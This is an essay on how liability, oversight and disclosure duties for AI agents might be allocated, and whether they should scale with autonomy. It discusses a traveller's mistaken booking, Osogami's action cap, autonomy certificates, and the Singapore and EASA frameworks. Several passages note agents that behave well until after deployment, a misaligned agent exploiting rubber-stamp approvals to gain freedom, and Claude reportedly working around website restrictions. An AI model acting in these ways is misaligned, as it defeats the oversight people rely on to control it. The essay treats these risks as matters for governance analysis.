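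AB 316 protects claimants by stopping developers and deployers from arguing that nobody chose what the agent did, but it doesn't make either of them liable. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and show that somebody else was at fault. For example, a developer can blame the deployer's settings, and the deployer can blame the model. Interface's proposal covers how to settle that dispute between them, so it is compatible with AB 316.

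The British statements leave the same dispute open. In data protection law, most duties fall on the "controller", who decides why and how an organisation processes personal data. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO was still asking who counts as the controller when an agent does the processing, and that the answers will feed into a statutory code. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, summarising the DRCF's foresight paper, reports that autonomy does not change responsibility but makes it harder to attribute among the model provider, the system provider and the deployer.

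The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has brought some developers within its reach based on what their agents do for customers. FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), a technology company could come under financial regulation if its agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. The developer of a highly autonomous agent that only compares mortgages for a magazine article might fall outside those rules.

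Where the law doesn't assign liability, companies divide losses by contract, as Ashurst suggests. These contracts give Interface's side its best practical argument. According to the brief, deployers often bear an unfair share of the losses because they have less bargaining power than the companies upstream. A small travel firm, for example, can't negotiate much with the maker of a leading model. A law that kept some liability with the developer regardless of the contract would help that firm, but it wouldn't need to mention autonomy.

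### When no company has both knowledge and control

Interface treats control as passing from the user to the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that developers always gain the control users lose. The paper studies regulation rather than tort, focusing on banks, online platforms and other regulated businesses, but its account of the supply chain is also relevant to tort.

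A developer trains the model and knows some of its weaknesses, but not how customers will use it. Other companies then adapt it for particular tasks, often with less technical skill than the developer. These integrators, which Reed and colleagues call deployers, sit between the developer and the business that uses the agent. A bank that uses the finished agent understands its own customers and the consequences of a mistake, but may not know about a fault the developer found.

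The bank may lack that information because a supplier kept it confidential or never noticed the risk. Some risks arise only when several companies' components interact, so no company could have found them alone. An agent can add to the difficulty by recruiting other agents as it works.

Reed and colleagues consider whether the law could treat the agent like an employee or a machine. They object that an agent's mistakes are harder to predict than an employee's, that its risk tolerance may differ from its user's and that its explanations of its own decisions are unreliable. They add that the law doesn't impose absolute responsibility for agents or machines, since much depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions people took. If nobody could have foreseen the error, the victim may get no compensation in negligence, whatever the agent's autonomy level.

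The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated business remaining primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, and a rule that holds its customers primarily responsible would suit a large supplier of AI. But the paper also argues for regulating developers and integrators, which would suit Microsoft less.

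This is a better basis for dividing losses than Interface's broad category of "developer", which covers everyone who builds the model, the surrounding software or the agent's functions. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible, so an injured person wouldn't have to work out which one made the mistake. But the companies would still have to divide the loss among themselves, and the agent's autonomy level doesn't show whether the fault was in the model or in the software around it. Interface's division into developers and users also has no separate category for a deployer, such as an employer or a shop, that sets the agent's permissions without building it or giving it each task.

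### A wrong €2,000 booking

Suppose a traveller asks an online travel company's agent for a long weekend in Lisbon in May. The agent books non-refundable flights and a hotel for March, at a cost of €2,000. The travel company is the deployer, and another company developed the agent.

Reed and colleagues cite a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, which countries can choose to adopt. Under it, the user of an automated system is bound by the transaction unless the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. An airline would keep the money from an ordinary order for March because it has no reason to suspect a mistake. It might have reason if the agent had ordered the same seat forty times. The airline's position is the same whether or not the traveller approved the purchase.

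Approval matters more when the traveller tries to recover the €2,000. If the agent displayed the March dates clearly and the traveller clicked "approve", then under Interface's reasoning the traveller bears most of the loss, because they had the last chance to stop the purchase. If the screen showed only the price, the traveller had no chance to catch the mistake, and the screen's designer should bear much more of the loss, even though the agent's autonomy level and the traveller's click are the same.

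Now take away the approval step. Interface would move liability towards the developer, and at level 5 perhaps make it strict. Yet several histories could lie behind the same unapproved purchase:

- The traveller turned approvals off after a clear warning that the agent sometimes confuses dates.
- The travel company removed the approval step to increase sales and set no spending limit.
- The developer knew that an update had made the agent misread months, and told nobody.

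A sensible court would divide the loss differently in each case, although the agent acted with the same autonomy in all of them. If the court put a quarter of the fault on the traveller in the first case, the traveller could recover at most €1,500. AB 316 would stop both companies from blaming the agent's autonomy, but it wouldn't set each party's share of the fault. Strict liability for the developer would give the traveller a simpler claim. In the second case, though, the developer would pay for the travel company's decision unless it could recover the money afterwards.

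Autonomy is still useful evidence because it shows how many chances the traveller had to intervene, and so how much care a court can fairly expect of them. Assigning the agent a fixed level would add little to those facts, and the parties would first have to agree on the level, which is hard when one setting can change it.

Tort law may not cover this loss at all. Interface counts incorrect purchases among the more tangible harms agents cause, but the traveller has suffered no injury or property damage. English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss without a special relationship between the parties. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective products including software, covers injury, property damage and lost data. The traveller would probably do better to rely on the contract with the travel company or on consumer law. The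 travel company would then have to recover what it could from the developer under a contract the developer probably wrote.

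## Should oversight and disclosure duties rise with an agent's autonomy?

Unlike liability rules, oversight and disclosure duties apply before anyone has suffered a loss. The argument for tying them to autonomy is that if nobody watches an agent, nobody catches its mistakes before they take effect. EU law accepts a loose version of this argument, since Article 14(3) makes autonomy one factor in how much oversight a high-risk system needs. Some researchers want a firmer rule, with a number that a regulator could enforce.

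### A cap on consecutive actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) makes the most literal proposal, which is to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, worries about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes.

The EU already uses training compute as a threshold for models. If experience shows that models trained with up to 10^24 operations pose very low risk, a regulator might accept models trained with up to 10^25 as low risk, because they use only ten times as much compute as familiar ones. Osogami thinks this inference fails for agents that plan, because much of their ability comes from computation they do after training, while they work. Regulators would struggle to measure that computation, because agents can store results, reuse them and pass them to one another. Software can, however,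 count an agent's actions, which are the only way it affects the world.

Under the cap, an agent may take T consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions pose very low risk, whatever the situation at the start. If runs of 49 actions have proved very safe, the agent may take 50. It must then finish, shut down or continue under a person's supervision. The cap rises to 51 only when the evidence for 50 is as good as it was for 49. A developer or deployer would file three things with a regulator, which would then decide whether to allow the agent:

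- the action space, a description of everything the agent may do on its own
- the autonomy limit, with an explanation of how the developer counts actions
- the safety evidence from shorter sequences, such as test results and past performance

The analogy with training compute is weaker than it looks. Each step on the compute scale is a tenfold increase, while the simplest version of the cap rises by one action at a time, so an agent would need 950 rounds of evidence to get from 50 actions to 1,000. Testing "all" sequences is also impossible, because even an agent with only 20 possible actions has about ten trillion sequences of ten actions. The evidence would have to come from samples and experience, but Osogami warns in the same paper that a dangerous agent might behave well until some date after it is deployed.

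Developers would also decide what counts as one action. An action could be sending one email or running a script that sends 5,000. Osogami expects developers to choose definitions that let their agents do useful work, but this incentive also favors coarser definitions, which let an agent do more under the same cap. In response, Osogami argues that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to check individually. If enforced, this standard would keep many coding and browser agents off the market, since they can write new programs or click on almost anything.

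Osogami concedes that length is "not a direct proxy for risk" and claims only that longer sequences make more outcomes possible, including harmful ones. For teams of agents, the cap would apply to a graph of all their actions, but Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. These gaps have grown since 2025, because developers now run agents in teams for days at a time. A cap low enough to be reassuring would constantly interrupt such teams. Osogami does intend to slow the spread of autonomy, but the cap looks unworkable as a general rule for agents. The filings are more promising, because a list of what an agent may do and when it must stop would fill some of the gaps that the 2025 AI Agent Index found in developers' disclosures.

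### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues would certify the user's role instead of counting actions. Their autonomy certificate is a digital document that gives the highest level, from L1 to L5, at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. An outside body would issue it, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

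The developer would give the issuer private access to a working agent, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at, say, L3 and no higher. The issuer would run its own tests and then either grant the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, it would have to renew the certificate. A certificate permits the agent to operate up to the stated level but doesn't certify that it is safe there. Safety testers could still use the level to decide what to examine. For an L5 agent they might concentrate on long-term planning, and for an L3 agent on whether it consults its user at the right moments.

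The proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", needs more work because it mixes competence with autonomy, which the same essay argues should be kept separate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help and counts as L5 if it reaches the pass mark. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then consultation and so on until the agent passes, and the least help it needed determines its level. An agent that never consults anyone and gets half its tasks wrong is L5 by definition, because it runs without supervision, but it would miss the pass mark in the first round and would not be graded L5. A better test would check whether the agent ever acts without the approval it is supposed to seek.

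In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building the most autonomous agents, meaning systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

In *Mind the Gap*, Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego call "levels of autonomy" a fallacy. A chatbot can produce one answer and stop, whereas an agent runs in a loop until the task ends. In each round, the model writes text, and the surrounding software parses it as a tool command, runs it, and returns the result to the model. Removing a chatbot's human reviewer doesn't create this loop, so Osmond and Jego see chatbots and agents as different in kind.

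They are right about the loop, and it would make a good test of which systems a law on agents should cover. But it doesn't follow that all agents are equally autonomous. They themselves describe autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the tool's action. A developer can put that step before every action, before payments only, or nowhere. If an agent makes 40 tool calls, a person might confirm all of them, three of them or none. The loop is the same each time, and the amount of confirmation differs by degree. (The count alone is a poor guide, of course, because those three calls may be the only ones that could hurt anybody.)

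Osmond and Jego's other objection is harder to answer. They argue that defining agentic AI as levels 4 and 5 would create a safe harbour for level 3 agents, which already have tools and run in a loop. Their level 3 agent uses a single model to plan and act without persistence, which differs from Feng's L3, but the objection applies to both scales. An L3 agent with access to a company's customer database can do plenty of damage between consultations. A law could avoid the safe harbour by imposing duties on any agent that runs in a loop and increasing them with autonomy. It would then cover a huge number of harmless agents, and the regulator would need some way to decide which agents deserve attention.

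### A photo sorter and a payroll agent

A rule based on autonomy alone would put heavier duties on an L5 agent that sorts a family's photographs than on an L4 agent that maintains a company's payroll. The photo sorter puts 10,000 pictures into albums overnight without supervision. It can move pictures but can't delete or share them. The payroll agent can change the salaries and bank details of 400 employees, but a manager must approve each change.

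If the sorter misfiles one picture in twenty, it makes 500 mistakes, but the family can drag the pictures back. The payroll agent might make only one mistake a year that the manager misses, but that mistake could send somebody's monthly wages to a stranger's account. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) explain that the design of the oversight determines whether a person has to approve an action, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. They rate what an agent can do on a separate five-level scale, which runs from working only with the text supplied to making changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

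Autonomy still matters for the payroll agent, because more errors would get through without the manager's approval. But approval mainly reduces how often mistakes take effect, and does little to limit the damage when they do. The photo sorter's risk could also jump with no change in autonomy, for example if its developer let it publish albums.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes grading agents on four properties instead of one: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change, and in what kind of environment), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). It gives the Go program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same autonomy grade, A.3. But AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a board game, while Claude gets E.3.

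Each of the four grades would inform a different decision. Higher autonomy calls for closer monitoring while the agent works, and higher efficacy calls for stricter safety requirements. Complex goals make it harder to check that an agent is doing what people want, so they call for better verification. Generality helps to show whether rules for one sector are enough. Four grades are much more informative than a single level, but the efficacy grade has a gap. Its categories are simulated environments, environments where humans carry out the agent's suggestions, and physical environments. A payroll agent that acts without human approval fits none of these well, since it moves real money but no physical objects. A regulator would also still have to turn the four grades into duties.

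Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) do take that step in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, for organisations that assess their own agents. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. One high score puts the agent in the top tier, and so does L5 by itself. They rightly avoid relying on the average, because an agent with one score of 3 and eleven scores of 1 averages only 1.17, which would hide a serious danger. But the rule puts too many agents in the top tier. Long-term memory alone is enough, and the photo sorter is placed there alongside the payroll agent.

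| Basis for the duties | Photo sorter | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level alone | heavier, at L5 | lighter, at L4 |
| Osogami's cap | soon reaches the limit | frequent approvals keep its runs short |
| Liu and colleagues' tiers | top tier | top tier |
| Permissions and reversibility | light | heavy |

### Tesla and the Level 2 label

Any boundary also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The car industry's scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and at Level 2 the driver must supervise the car at all times. California's testing rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3 and require companies to get a permit and to report both collisions and "disengagements", cases where the technology fails or a test driver has to take over.

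In late 2020, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features were Level 2, so it did not file disengagement reports for customers' use of them, even though the cars could steer themselves through city streets. The DMV accepted that classification at first, then told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. The department's 2025 proposal to overhaul the reports kept the reporting threshold at Level 3.

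Tesla's label was defensible because the scale depends on the role the manufacturer designs for the driver, and Tesla told drivers to pay attention. Yet in December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers about how much the cars could do by themselves. Feng's scale for agents also depends on the role designed for the user, so a company could label a product honestly and still avoid the duties its use seems to call for.

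Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes, whether they involve Level 2 systems or more automated ones. The duty applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so manufacturers must still report a crash if the system switched itself off just before impact. A similar rule for agents could require a report whenever an agent causes a serious loss or enters a system without permission, whatever the agent's autonomy level.

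Adding approval prompts is an easy way to lower an agent's autonomy level, but it may do little to lower the risk. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that earns money by itself with an L4 agent that needs one click from its user to do the same, and they consider the risks similar. They also worry that bored users will approve things without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom. If the payroll manager approves 400 changes in 20 seconds, the company has very little oversight even though it has an approval step.

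### Duties set by permissions and stakes

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in January 2026, says the risk of an agent's actions depends on several factors rather than a single boundary, including the actions' scope and reversibility and the agent's autonomy. It separates autonomy from the "action-space", which covers the tools an agent may use, the systems it can reach and whether it can change data or only read it. It advises organisations to limit the action-space first, then require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA considers it impractical at scale for humans to continuously oversee everything agents do.

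This approach gives sensible results for the two agents above. The family could let the photo sorter run unsupervised, while the company would keep an approval step for changes to bank details and perhaps drop it for corrections to a job title. The framework also does much of what Osmond and Jego ask for, though they criticise an earlier Singapore document, from 2020.

IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It lists four degrees of human involvement, citing Feng's scale, but uses them to describe agents, not to trigger duties. It also recommends that organisations monitor how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond, which would expose the 20-second payroll review. But a low override rate could mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. Planting a few errors would help to tell which.

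Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm, and the term "high-stakes" is loose enough for a company to understate the risk of its own agents' actions. A binding version would need a list of actions that always count as high-stakes, such as payments above a set amount or the deletion of records.

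Aviation has a stricter model that does use numbered levels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes four, from Level 0, where AI only gathers and analyses information, to Level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA uses the levels partly to decide which rules to develop first. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency's November 2025 proposal prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2, where AI assists people or works with them. EASA is still exploring Level 3, in a concept paper it put out for comment in June 2026.

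EASA (2026) wants the evidence a maker needs to match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system", so the system's autonomy level alone doesn't determine it. Suppose a tool looks for cracks in photographs of aircraft parts. If an inspector independently checks every part, the tool may need no formal qualification. If the airline trusts the tool's all-clear, the tool does need qualification, and the requirements grow with the danger of a missed crack. Reliance is a better measure than the presence of a human because it takes account of whether that person actually checks. EASA itself warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The approach may be hard to copy for general-purpose agents, though, since aviation authorities can ask what a system is for and where it will operate before they approve it.

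ExxonMobil assesses the risks of its own agents before deciding how much autonomy to allow them, instead of basing oversight on a preset autonomy level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which first assesses what an agent is technically able to do and uses that to set an upper limit on its autonomy. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering reversibility and who would answer for a failure. If it isn't, they lower the permitted level, and if even the lowest level is too risky, the developers must redesign the application. Because reviewers set the level after assessing the risk, a low level doesn't exempt an agent from assessment. However, the company is judging itself, and a regulator would want to see its reasoning.

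Oversight duties could follow the same order. An agent that can make costly or irreversible changes would need effective controls at any autonomy level, and a company that wanted to remove human approval would have to show that another safeguard catches the errors. Disclosure could begin with Osogami's first two filings (the agent's permitted actions and the points at which it must stop) and a list of its irreversible actions. For agents with similar permissions, it makes sense to ask for more detailed logs from those that run unsupervised, because no human witness can explain afterwards what happened.

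Tying duties to autonomy works only if agents stay within their permissions. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, which shows that neither an autonomy label nor a list of permissions guarantees what an agent will do. Regulators would need evidence that technical limits withstand an agent's attempts to get past them, and incident reports when those limits fail.
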